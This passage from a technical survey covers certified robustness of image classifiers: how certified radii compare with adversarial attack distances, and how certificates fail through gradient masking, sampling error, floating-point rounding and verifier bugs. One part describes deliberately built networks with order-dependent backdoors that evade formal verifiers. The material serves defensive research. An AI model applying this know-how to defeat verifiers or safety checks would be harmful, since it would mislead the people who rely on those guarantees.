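On MNIST, the exact distance is only 9 percent above the certified radius. With the weakest attack, the ratio of mean attack distance to mean certified radius is 3.3, because the attack finds distances three times the exact ones. ABS has the same ratio, but here we know that the attack causes nearly all of the gap. But in the small ReLU networks that Weng and colleagues tested, the bound caused most of the gap.

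Wang and colleagues show that the shortest perturbation need not point straight towards a training image of another class, contrary to a claim in earlier work. An attack that searches only in those directions can overestimate the shortest distance by an arbitrarily large factor. On MNIST, the distance it found was 18 percent too high even after trying ten images.

These exact results also help to assess the attacks that Schott and colleagues ran on their nearest-neighbour classifier. The shortest distance that any of those attacks found for each image had a median of 1.5, close to the exact mean of 1.491, whereas the Boundary Attack's median was 2.9. The near-match could be partly luck, because the two studies used different test images and different averages, but it suggests that the combined attacks came close to the true distance and that the Boundary Attack alone overestimated it by a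 factor of about two. In a sample of 100 quadratic programs, each solution lay on an average of 50 halfway surfaces at once. The closest misclassified image may therefore often lie in a sharp corner, where most random steps lead back to the right answer, as they do with binarized pixels.

The method becomes less conclusive when the classifier takes a vote among several neighbours, since the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Wang and colleagues tested this on images of the digits 0 and 8. With one neighbour, the mean certified radius was 2.268 and the mean distance of their best attack was 2.494. With nine neighbours, the radius fell slightly to 2.183, but the attack distance rose to 3.786. The classifier may have become more robust, or the attack may have become worse at finding short perturbations. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the exact distances.

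### Small networks, where a solver can find the exact distance

Exact distances are harder to compute for neural networks, but Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, did so on a much larger scale than earlier studies. They trained nine small networks for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, some with ordinary training and others with adversarial training. For more than 2,200 images from each data set, they compared the shortest L-infinity distance found by any of seven attacks with the result of MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

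On average, the attack pool's distances were 4.1 percent too large on MNIST and 2.2 percent too large on CIFAR-10. For 80 percent of the MNIST images and 98 percent of the CIFAR-10 images, the error was less than 1/255, the smallest possible change to a pixel in a standard image file. On networks like these, a gap ratio of 2 or 3 would therefore be almost entirely due to the looseness of the bound.

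The errors were also predictable. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the exact distances. Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that always overestimated the distance by 10 percent would be almost as useful as an exact method, because one could correct for the error. But a corrected distance is still an estimate, not a certified radius, and a correction fitted to small networks may be wrong for large ones.

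Most of this accuracy came from a few good attacks. On MNIST, three attacks gave nearly as good a fit as all seven: the basic iterative method, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the gradient-based relative of the Boundary Attack. Removing the two weakest methods (a single gradient step and random noise) made almost no difference. Marro and Lombardi conclude that the choice of attacks matters more than their number.

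There are several reasons to expect larger errors elsewhere. The networks were small and not very accurate. With ordinary training, they classified 90 to 96 percent of MNIST images and 48 to 56 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out the cases the solver could not finish (12 percent on MNIST and 16 percent on CIFAR-10). The attacks might have done worse on those cases if what made them hard to solve also made them hard to attack. Finally, the attacks had full access to ordinary networks with usable gradients, so the results don't show how well an attack would do on a model like Binary ABS, or how close a label-only attack would get.

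### A regression certificate with an average ratio of 3.4

Two 2026 studies compare new certificates with attacks on models whose exact distances are unknown. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* considers a smoothed model that predicts how far a handwritten digit is rotated. The certificate gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change by more than 10 degrees. To test it, the study ran a gradient attack on the smoothed model with five restarts, which took about a million model evaluations per image. A binary search then found the largest radius at which the attack failed to change the prediction by more than 10 degrees.

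As a sound comparison requires, the study used the same images and norm for the attack and the certificate, and calculated a ratio for each image. The median ratio was 3.48, the mean was 3.4, and most ratios were between 2 and 5. The next section discusses the two ratios that were below 1.

The mean ratio of 3.4 leaves out the 18 images on which the attack still failed at the search limit of 5.0. The certified radii averaged 0.156 over all 100 images and 0.146 over the 82 where the attack succeeded, so they averaged about 0.20 over the other 18. The ratios for those 18 must therefore average at least about 25. Including them would raise the mean to more than 7 but change the median much less. For these images, either the certificate is extremely conservative or the attack failed badly.

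If the search misses the worst perturbation, the attack radius comes out too large, because the binary search then moves on to larger perturbations. The study instead warns that the radius may be too small in this case.

The study includes two certificates for the same smoothed model, which helps to separate the bound's error from the attack's. The full certificate uses the model's mean, variance and gradient, while the simpler one omits the gradient. At the same noise level, the simpler certificate gave an average radius of only 0.059, compared with 0.156 for the full one. The attack distances would be the same for both, so the simpler certificate's ratios would be roughly 2.6 times as large. At least that factor of 2.6 in its gap would come from the bound, but it is unknown how much of the remaining factor of 3.4 does.

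### An L-infinity attack compared with an L2 bound

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* applies smoothing to language models that classify descriptions of network traffic. It adds noise only to the features that an attacker can control directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers, and certifies an L2 radius for changes to those features. The study compares certified accuracy at an L2 radius with L-infinity attacks whose limit is the same number, such as 0.05.

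These two limits allow very different changes. One of the data sets, CIC-IDS-2018, has 14 controllable features. If an attacker changes each of them by 0.05, the perturbation has an L2 length of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19, nearly four times the certified radius. The study gives this conversion and reports certified accuracy at the larger radius as well:

| | CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3-8B | HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3-8B |
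|---|---|---|
| Controllable features | 14 | 25 |
| Certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.05 | 67.5% | 81.7% |
| L2 radius that covers an L-infinity limit of 0.05 | 0.187 | 0.250 |
| Certified accuracy at that radius | 55.0% | 65.0% |

The last row is the right one to compare with the attacks. For the larger attack limit of 0.15, the required L2 radii are 0.56 and 0.75. But with noise of 0.25 and 200 samples per input, smoothing cannot certify any radius above about 0.46, so the certified accuracy at that limit is zero. The study nevertheless lists figures of 59.4 and 70.0 percent next to the attack results.

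The attacks were also weak. The study generated them against a model based on decision trees and tried them on the smoothed language model. On HIKARI-2021, they succeeded in 1.6 percent of cases with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and never with a limit of 0.15. An attacker with the larger limit could have reused the perturbations that worked under the smaller one, so the zero success rate at 0.15 must understate what an attacker could achieve. Even without smoothing, fewer than 5 percent of the attacks on that data set succeeded.

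The study calls this comparison a consistency check, not a proof. Because of the mismatch, the comparison can't measure how tight the certificate is, and even a successful attack would not necessarily contradict the certificate. A proper test would attack the smoothed language model directly, change only the controllable features, and measure the perturbations in L2. PopSkipJump could do this using only the model's noisy labels, but it would need thousands of queries per input, each to a model with eight billion parameters.

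## When a wrong answer turns up inside the claimed radius

A gap ratio below 1 means that an attack changed the classifier's answer inside the bound's claimed safe radius. This happened for two of the 82 images in the regression study described above. The claimed radius may have been only an estimate, a statistical guarantee may have failed at its permitted rate, or the program may have differed from the mathematical model in the proof. All of these explanations are more likely than a false theorem. Some of these errors are large enough for a boundary attack to find, but others affect only the thirteenth decimal place or appear only on a computer that the tester hasn't used.

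### CLEVER, an estimate that resembles a bound

CLEVER is a robustness score for networks that are too large to certify. As Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, explain, it starts from a valid Lipschitz bound. Let g be the score of the original class minus the score of a target class. If the gradient of g is never longer than L within a distance R of the input x, no perturbation smaller than

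min(g(x)/L, R)

can make the target class win. Finding the true L takes too much computation, so CLEVER estimates it:

1. It draws random points within R of the input and computes the length of the gradient at each. For an ImageNet network, Weng and colleagues used 200 batches of 1,024 points.
2. It keeps the longest gradient from each batch.
3. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This is a distribution for extreme values that has a finite upper limit, and CLEVER uses the limit as L.

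The fitted limit can be higher than any gradient in the sample, but it will still be too low if every sample misses the steepest places.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructs a classifier that gives wrong answers inside the radius CLEVER claims. The classifier rounds every input value up to the next multiple of 1/255, then passes the result to an ordinary, fragile network. Standard images already consist of multiples of 1/255, so the rounding hardly affects the answers on them. Between those multiples the classifier's output is constant, so almost every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore returns its largest possible score, R, as it would for a constant classifier.

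CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a staircase function has none because it jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up a fraction p of each step, their slope is 1/p, so narrower ramps are steeper and less likely to contain a sampled value. For CIFAR-10, 20,000 sampled images contain about 61 million values. If the ramps cover a billionth of each step, there is about a 94 percent chance that none of these values falls on a ramp.

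In their reply, Weng and colleagues leave the staircase out of the gradient calculation. They round each sampled image, then take the gradient of the rest of the network at the rounded image. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients, reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 and JPEG compression. With the second most likely class as the target, the average L2 score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average perturbation of 0.206, so masking no longer inflated the score.

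This deals with a staircase that the tester knows about. Goodfellow had already allowed that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates to a user who could find the cause of the masking and remove it. His objection was that CLEVER gives no warning of masking that the user hasn't noticed, and the reply doesn't change that. Weng and colleagues also point out that CLEVER uses the logits, which avoids saturation in the final layer, but units in earlier layers can still saturate.

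The corrected score also applies to the network without its staircase. With 3 bits per channel, the staircase rounds every value from 0 to 31 down to 0, and every value from 32 to 63 down to 32. Raising a value from 31 to 32 therefore changes the network's input by 32 levels, but the corrected gradient treats it as a change of one level. The true distance for the whole classifier could be much smaller than the score. An average score below the average attack distance doesn't rule this out, because the attack may also have overestimated the distance.

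A method that is supposed to give a proof can also rely on an estimate. Lipschitz certificates need the spectral norm of each layer, which is often computed by power iteration. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that power iteration approaches the true value from below. If stopping early gives a network a Lipschitz constant of 2.7 instead of 3, a margin of 6 gives a radius of 1.57 instead of 1.41. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so stopping it early can only make the radius smaller.

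A boundary attack is a good test of CLEVER because it doesn't use gradients and CLEVER's overestimate can be large, although very coarse rounding can defeat the attack too, as it did with Binary ABS. A boundary attack would rarely expose the error from power iteration, because Lipschitz bounds are usually loose by much more than 11 percent and the inflated radius would still be below the true distance.

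### How many failures a smoothing certificate allows

A failure rate of 0.1 percent limits the average number of wrong radii over 10,000 inputs to ten, but a single test set can have more. If the failures are independent, their number has a standard deviation of about √10, or 3.2. More than 18 failures would then occur in less than 1 percent of test sets, and more than 20 in only about one in 600.

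The failures aren't always independent. Voráček and Hein (2022) save time in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* by drawing one set of noise and using it for every image. Each certificate still has the same failure rate, but an unlucky set of noise can make many certificates wrong at once. The average number of failures is still at most ten, but this only guarantees that the probability of 50 or more failures is at most 10/50, or 20 percent. Anyone who finds 50 counterexamples should therefore certify those inputs again with fresh noise before blaming the method.

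Most permitted failures are also too small for an attack to detect. A certificate fails when its lower confidence limit on the vote share is above the true share, usually by very little. If the true share is 0.99 and the limit is 0.9901, the claimed radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.165 when it should be 1.163. For most classifiers, the true distance to the decision boundary is well above both numbers. A handful of clear counterexamples would therefore be suspicious, even if the permitted failure rate allowed that many.

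The attack is also subject to sampling error. Suppose the original class's true share of the votes is 51 percent at some point near the boundary. It will still lose a vote over 100 noisy copies about 38 percent of the time, so an attack that tries many such points will soon appear to succeed. A fresh sample of 10,000 copies confirms a majority for the wrong class at the 0.1 percent level only if that class gets at least about 51.6 percent of the votes.

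This may explain a disputed result. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, report breaking up to 21 percent of smoothing certificates on MNIST, although the permitted failure rate was 0.1 percent. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. They suspect that the attack relied on a simple majority vote at each point and tried enough points to get a wrong answer by chance.

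The regression study found two violations among 82 images. If the bound failed 0.1 percent of the time, the chance of two or more failures would be only about 0.3 percent. But the attack also had to estimate the smoothed prediction from samples, so it may have recorded a change slightly above the 10-degree limit when the true change was slightly below it. Recalculating both the bound and the prediction under attack with fresh samples would be the obvious check.

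### Rounding in the certifier

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, about 7 significant digits in the 32-bit format and 16 in the 64-bit format. If rounding makes a computed radius slightly larger than the true one, there may be counterexamples in the gap between the two.

Jin and colleagues designed a "rounding search" to find wrong answers inside the claimed radius. It first finds the direction of the nearest point on the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, this is the direction of the weight vector. For a ReLU network, the search repeatedly treats the network as linear around the current point. It then moves the full computed radius in that direction and tries thousands of neighbouring points that differ only in the last digits of their coordinates.

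The computed length of the perturbation is also subject to rounding, so the table gives success rates under two rules. The weak rule requires the length as normally computed to be at most the radius, while the strong rule requires a guaranteed upper limit on the length to be at most the radius. A correct certificate would give 0 percent in every row.

| | Weak rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | over 50% | about 5% |
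| Linear SVM on MNIST, highest of 45 models | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| ReLU network with 100 hidden units, mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tested |
| ReLU network with one hidden unit, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |

An SVM is a classifier trained to separate two classes, here two different digits, by as wide a margin as possible. β-CROWN is a verifier that uses bound propagation.

The large drop under the strong rule shows that many of the weak-rule successes depended on rounding in the perturbation's length. For the network results, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example, then tested whether the verifier would certify a radius exactly equal to its distance from the original input. The 15.83 percent is therefore the share of deliberately borderline cases that the solver got wrong, and ordinary certificates would fail much less often. On a network they had trained to have only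 positive hidden weights, the share was 60.76 percent.

An ordinary boundary attack would almost never find these points. Suppose the true distance is 4 and the claimed radius is too large by 10⁻¹³. A straight line from the input reaches the boundary within the claimed radius only if its direction is within about a hundred-thousandth of a degree of the best one. By the cosine formula given earlier, HopSkipJump would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ labels to estimate a direction that accurately in a single round on MNIST. Jin and colleagues say that standard gradient attacks also miss these points, partly because rounding errors don't follow the gradient.

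Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius would not always be enough. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose radius was wrong by about 1,000. That error is small relative to the radius itself, which is at least 3 × 10¹⁶, but the example shows that no fixed margin suits every scale. They recommend calculating the radius with interval arithmetic and rounding every interval outwards. Using the lower limit of the resulting interval as the certified radius reduced their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

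### Rounding in the network

A certifier's result can be wrong if the network makes rounding errors, even if the certifier makes none. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) gave early examples for two verifiers. According to Jin and colleagues, it adjusted the brightness of test images to create inputs on which the verifier failed, so the counterexamples were not inside the certified radii of the original images.

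Murray tested whether the looseness of Lipschitz bounds is enough to absorb such errors. The certifier computes in exact fractions and has been formally verified. Murray found 30 counterexamples for each of three networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, but at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii people normally certify, such as 0.3 for MNIST.

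Murray then gave the same networks weights that an attacker might choose. Adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer, and subtracting its effect in the output layer, changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.06 apart, so the small differences that decide the class are lost to rounding. The altered MNIST network kept 98.33 percent accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those certified images, the search found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent.

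An ordinary attack can find these violations, since Murray found them with a standard gradient method restricted to 8-bit images. A label-only attack might also find some, provided it runs on the 32-bit network.

Rounding makes the output jump between inputs that are arbitrarily close, so the network as executed has no Lipschitz constant, and using a larger one would not repair the certificate. Murray instead calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere within the radius and subtracts this from the margin. The new certifier rejects every false certificate that the searches found. On MNIST, the share of images it certifies falls only from 95.74 to 95.50 percent. On CIFAR-10, the share falls from 46.12 to 18.90 percent, although using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raises it to 32.95 percent.

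### Noise that leaves a trace

Rounding can also cause very large violations. Voráček and Hein demonstrated this for randomized smoothing with a classifier whose input is a single number. Adding noise to 210/255 and rounding the sum can produce only some of the numbers that a computer can store. The base classifier checks whether its input is one of them by subtracting 210/255, adding it back and comparing the result with the input. Noisy copies of 210/255 always pass this test, but only 46 percent of noisy copies of 0 do. With σ = 0.5, smoothing therefore certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the majority vote is different at 0, which is 0.82 away.

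The smoothing theorem assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap, so that votes for one carry information about the other. But in floating-point arithmetic, the last digits of a noisy copy can reveal which input the noise was added to. The effect is much stronger for images, where the classifier can check thousands of values. For CIFAR-10 images and σ = 1, Voráček and Hein obtained a certified radius of 3.81. Raising 512 randomly chosen values by 1/255, an L2 distance of only 0.09, reduced the vote for the certified class to 20 percent or less. Since random changes refute this certificate, a boundary attack on the smoothed classifier should easily do so too.

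They fix this by choosing each noisy pixel directly from a list of whole-number levels, with probabilities calculated in exact arithmetic. The result contains no trace of the original. In the one-number example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, below the true distance.

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25, the repaired method certified 60.0 percent of 500 images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 60.2 percent for the standard method. The small difference suggests ordinary training doesn't produce classifiers that rely on these digits. The repaired method took 9.87 seconds per image when the images shared noise and 31.70 seconds with fresh noise for each image. The standard method took 9.82 seconds.

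### The program that actually runs

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes between bounding a network's exact output and bounding what a deployed program computes. The two can differ because floating-point sums depend on the precision and on the order of the terms. For example, 32-bit arithmetic rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, or if we subtract before adding the 1, the result is 1. Graphics processors often add terms in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

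Szász and colleagues added a unit that computes such a sum to an MNIST network. Depending on the result, the network either works normally, with 98.11 percent accuracy, or gives wrong answers, with 0.11 percent accuracy. One kind of backdoor reacts to the precision. Three others, called Order1, Order2 and Order3, react to the order of the terms and are increasingly hard for verifiers to detect.

The researchers ran the order-based backdoors in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. Order1 activated in five of them, Order2 in one and Order3 in none. On one graphics processor, the network with Order1 had 0.11 percent accuracy when it classified images one at a time and 98.11 percent when it classified ten at once.

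They then gave the first 100 MNIST test images to eight verifiers. "Found" means that the verifier certified none of the images, which is the right result for a network with a backdoor.

| | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | found | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | found | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN (three set-ups) | missed | found | missed | missed |
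| GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly and RefinePoly | missed | found | found | missed |
| DeepZ and RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

Interval arithmetic doesn't prevent these failures because it covers only the rounding errors that arise when terms are added in the verifier's order. Adding them in another order can give a result outside the interval. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on Order2 to luck, for example because some methods use wider intervals. The failures on Order3 are less serious in practice, since no tested environment triggered that order, but nobody can list every order that future hardware might use.

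They suggest that bound propagation would be sound for a deployed network if the deployment always used the same order of operations, precision and rounding, and the verifier followed all three exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, but they don't offer a repaired verifier.

Another approach is to verify the network's program code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems each. In the basic configuration, the verifier ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162 problems, running out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC solved 371 but reported 121 violations that didn't exist.

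Even a perfect boundary attack can reveal a deployment failure only if it runs in the environment where the failure occurs. In that environment, measuring clean accuracy would expose these particular backdoors without any attack.

### Bugs in verifiers

Ordinary programming errors can produce false proofs too. The counterexamples in *SoundnessBench* exposed one in auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds. The library assumed that the windows of an average-pooling layer, which averages small patches of an image, never overlap, so its bounds were wrong when they did. Agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both use auto_LiRPA, and for one network both wrongly reported a proof of stability for all nine inputs with a hidden counterexample.

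Attacks would probably not have caught this error. The benchmark kept only counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each had found. In two networks that its creators examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network answered correctly, although perturbations of up to 0.2 and 0.5 were permitted. A boundary attack could easily miss such a small region of wrong answers.

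The yearly competition for neural network verifiers has since used these problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that all of them have counterexamples, so a claimed proof probably indicates a bug.

The 2026 competition also changed how it checks counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier rules let a counterexample exceed the problem's limits by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another submitted a counterexample just outside the permitted region, and both would count as correct. Now the input must be inside the region exactly. If the output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result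 doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof.

Under these rules, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and had one result marked incorrect. NeuralSAT solved 2,637, with 94 marked incorrect. Five of the thirteen tools had no incorrect results. The incorrect counts include missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so they don't measure false proofs alone.

### Investigating an apparent violation

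The most common explanations are also the quickest to check, so it makes sense to investigate in this order:

1. **Pixel scaling.** Recalculate the radius and the attack distance on the same scale.
2. **Norm.** Measure the perturbation in the norm that the certificate uses.
3. **Preprocessing.** Many programs rescale images before the network sees them. If this step divides pixel values by 0.25, a certified radius of 0.5 after rescaling covers only 0.125 in the original image, and an attack at 0.3 doesn't contradict it. Also save the attacked image in the format that the system accepts and classify it again, because rounding to 8 bits may restore the right answer.
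4. **Base or smoothed classifier.** Confirm that the attack used the classifier that the certificate covers, with the same weights.
5. **Random seed.** Certify the original input again with fresh noise, and classify the attacked input with a separate, large sample. If violations persist, compare their number over the whole test set with the permitted failure rate.
6. **Rounding.** Compute an upper limit on the perturbation's length with interval arithmetic, and run the network in higher precision. If the wrong answer disappears in higher precision, the theorem may be correct for the exact network, but the deployed one is still unsafe at that input.
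7. **The proof.** Run a second verifier that doesn't share code with the first, and test the method on networks small enough for an exact solver. Then check each step from the theorem to the program, including the printed formula. As with the ABS radius, the inequalities may be right and the formula wrong.

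## What a bound costs in clean accuracy and robust accuracy

A classifier that gives every input the same answer has an unlimited certified radius, because no perturbation can change that answer. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, such a classifier is right 10 percent of the time, so its certified accuracy is 10 percent at every radius. A large radius is useful only if the classifier is also accurate, and methods that enlarge the radius usually make the classifier less accurate.

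Averaging the radius over a test set doesn't solve this problem, even if wrong answers count against the classifier. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues define such an average for two classes, counting the certified radius of a misclassified input as negative. Suppose half the inputs are "no", with 60 percent of them at 0 on a line and 40 percent at 2. The other half are "yes", with 40 percent at 1 and 60 percent at 3. A classifier with boundaries halfway between neighbouring points gets everything right, and its average radius is 0.5. A classifier with the score x − 0.5 has one boundary and gets 20 percent of inputs wrong, but its average is 0.7. The score x − 100 gives "no" for every input, so it is wrong half the time, but its average is also 0.7. These two averages are equal because moving the single boundary adds as much to one class's average as it takes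 from the other's.

### Natural error and boundary error

A more useful way to account for the cost comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from the robust error, the share of inputs that are misclassified under at least one permitted perturbation, and split it in two:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

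The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted perturbation can move across the decision boundary. A constant classifier has no decision boundary, so all of its robust error is natural error.

In their example of a conflict between the two, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label switches every 0.1. If the attacker can move an input by up to 0.1, a classifier that labels every input correctly has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100 percent because every input is within 0.1 of a boundary. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a natural error of 50 percent and no boundary error. Its robust error is therefore 50 percent, half that of the perfectly accurate classifier and the lowest any classifier can achieve.

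Zhang and colleagues based a training method called TRADES on this split. Its loss has one term for wrong answers and another for the largest change in the network's output that a search can find within the permitted distance. A weight on the second term sets the balance between the two. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 under a 20-step gradient attack with an L-infinity radius of 0.031.

| Weight on stability | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Difference |
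|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8 points |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3 points |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1 points |

The last column estimates the boundary error. The estimate may be too low because the attack can miss perturbations. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases accuracy under attack by only 6 more points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, raising the weight over the same range lowered clean accuracy only from 99.41 to 99.16 percent.

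An input may lack a certificate because the classifier gets it wrong, because an attacker can change the classifier's prediction, or because the input is safe but the method can't prove it. Tighter bounds help only in the last case.

### How each method exchanges accuracy for radius

In randomized smoothing, the noise level σ controls the trade-off between certified radius and accuracy. To certify a radius of 0.58 with the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), the top class needs 99 percent of the votes if σ is 0.25 but only 88 percent if σ is 0.5. However, more noise hides more of the image, which lowers the vote shares and causes more wrong answers.

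*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports certified accuracy for ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 at two noise levels. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 75.3 percent at radius 0, 43.4 percent at an L2 radius of 0.5, and zero at a radius of 1. With σ = 0.5, the figures were 65.2, 41.3 and 23.2 percent. Using the higher noise level to certify some images at a radius of 1 therefore lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about ten points and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by about two.

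In a Lipschitz network, the exchange depends on the training loss. Take a network with one score f and a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the size of the score is itself a certified radius. Let y be +1 or −1 according to the true class. The usual loss for two classes is

log(1 + exp(−τyf)),

where Béthune and colleagues call τ the temperature. During training, each example pushes on the score with a strength proportional to 1/(1 + exp(τyf)). Compare an input that the network gets right with a radius of 0.5 and one that it gets wrong by 0.1. If τ is 100, the wrong one pushes with almost full strength and the right one hardly pushes at all, so training concentrates on mistakes. If τ is 0.1, the strengths are 0.50 and 0.49, so enlarging a radius that is already comfortable counts almost as much as correcting an error. As τ approaches zero, training maximizes the average radius from the four-point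 example, regardless of accuracy.

Other losses have a similar control. The hinge loss, max(0, m − yf), is zero once an input has a certified radius of m, so a larger margin m favours radius over accuracy. With well-chosen settings, a small Lipschitz network reached 88.2 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, designed a single architecture that, depending on the loss, reaches either 93.2 percent clean accuracy or 61.7 percent certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255, but nobody has trained it to reach both at once.

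Certified training has a similar tunable setting. Training against an attack minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack may miss the worst perturbation, while interval bound propagation gives an upper bound. Recent methods minimize a weighted mixture of the two, and the weight α on the interval loss controls how easy the network is to certify.

Too much weight on the interval loss lowers certified accuracy as well as clean accuracy. In results that Melis and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, training on interval bounds alone gave 67.5 percent clean and 56.0 percent certified accuracy, while a mixture called MTL-IBP gave 78.8 and 64.4 percent. When they lowered α in their own method on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply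 once the verifier could no longer handle the network.

### When training for a bound lowers robust accuracy

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found that certified training often produces a network that is less accurate on clean inputs and easier to attack than one produced by adversarial training.

They compared adversarial training with four kinds of certified training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. IBP and its faster version, FAST-IBP, use interval bounds, CROWN-IBP combines intervals with linear bounds, and COAP uses a tighter linear relaxation. They measured the robustness of all the networks with an extended version of AutoAttack rather than with certificates, so loose certificates can't explain the differences. The table compares adversarial training with the certified method that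 did best under attack, with error rates converted to accuracies and rounded.

| | Adversarial training: clean | Under attack | Best certified training: clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 83% | 62% | 66% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 76% | 30% | 46% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 72/255 | 83% | 61% | 43% | 37% |
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.4 | 99% | 68% | 98% | 90% |
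| MNIST, L2 1.0 | 99% | 95% | 95% | 81% |

In L2, adversarial training beat certified training in every comparison on both data sets, by up to 24 points under attack on CIFAR-10. In L-infinity, the results were mixed. Certified training was more robust on MNIST at every radius tested and slightly more robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but its clean accuracy there was 30 points lower. On TinyImageNet, certified training was up to 35 points lower in clean accuracy and up to 20 points lower in accuracy under attack.

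For the L2 radius of 72/255, two of the four certified methods produced networks with 10 percent accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack, which is what a constant classifier achieves on ten classes. Training had apparently produced networks that give the same output for every input, which are the easiest to certify.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to the number of unstable neurons, meaning ReLU units that some permitted perturbations switch on and others switch off. These units make a relaxation loose, so when there are many of them, training penalizes the network for outputs that no permitted perturbation can produce. The network then has to become simpler than it needs to be to resist real attacks, which lowers its accuracy with and without an attack.

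To test this, they used artificial data on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, where the classifier has to say which sphere a point is on. They changed one condition at a time:

- **Radius.** A larger permitted perturbation widened the gap between COAP and adversarial training.
- **Distance between the spheres.** Moving the spheres closer together widened the gap to as much as 30 points in clean accuracy and 35 in robust accuracy.
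- **Direction.** The attacker could move only along a fixed set of random directions. Adding directions made it more likely that one of them pointed towards the nearest boundary, and the gap grew to as much as 25 points in clean accuracy and 45 in robust accuracy. A search along each line gives the exact robust accuracy here, so a weak attack can't be the reason.

All three changes also increased the number of unstable neurons during training. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else about a network fixed.

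In the experiments, COAP, the tightest relaxation compared, did best in L2 and also on CIFAR-10 at the small L-infinity radius of 2/255. This complicates an older finding that training with loose interval bounds often works better than training with tight ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes that finding partly to interval bounds producing a smoother loss, which is easier to minimize.

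### Whether the images themselves force a trade-off

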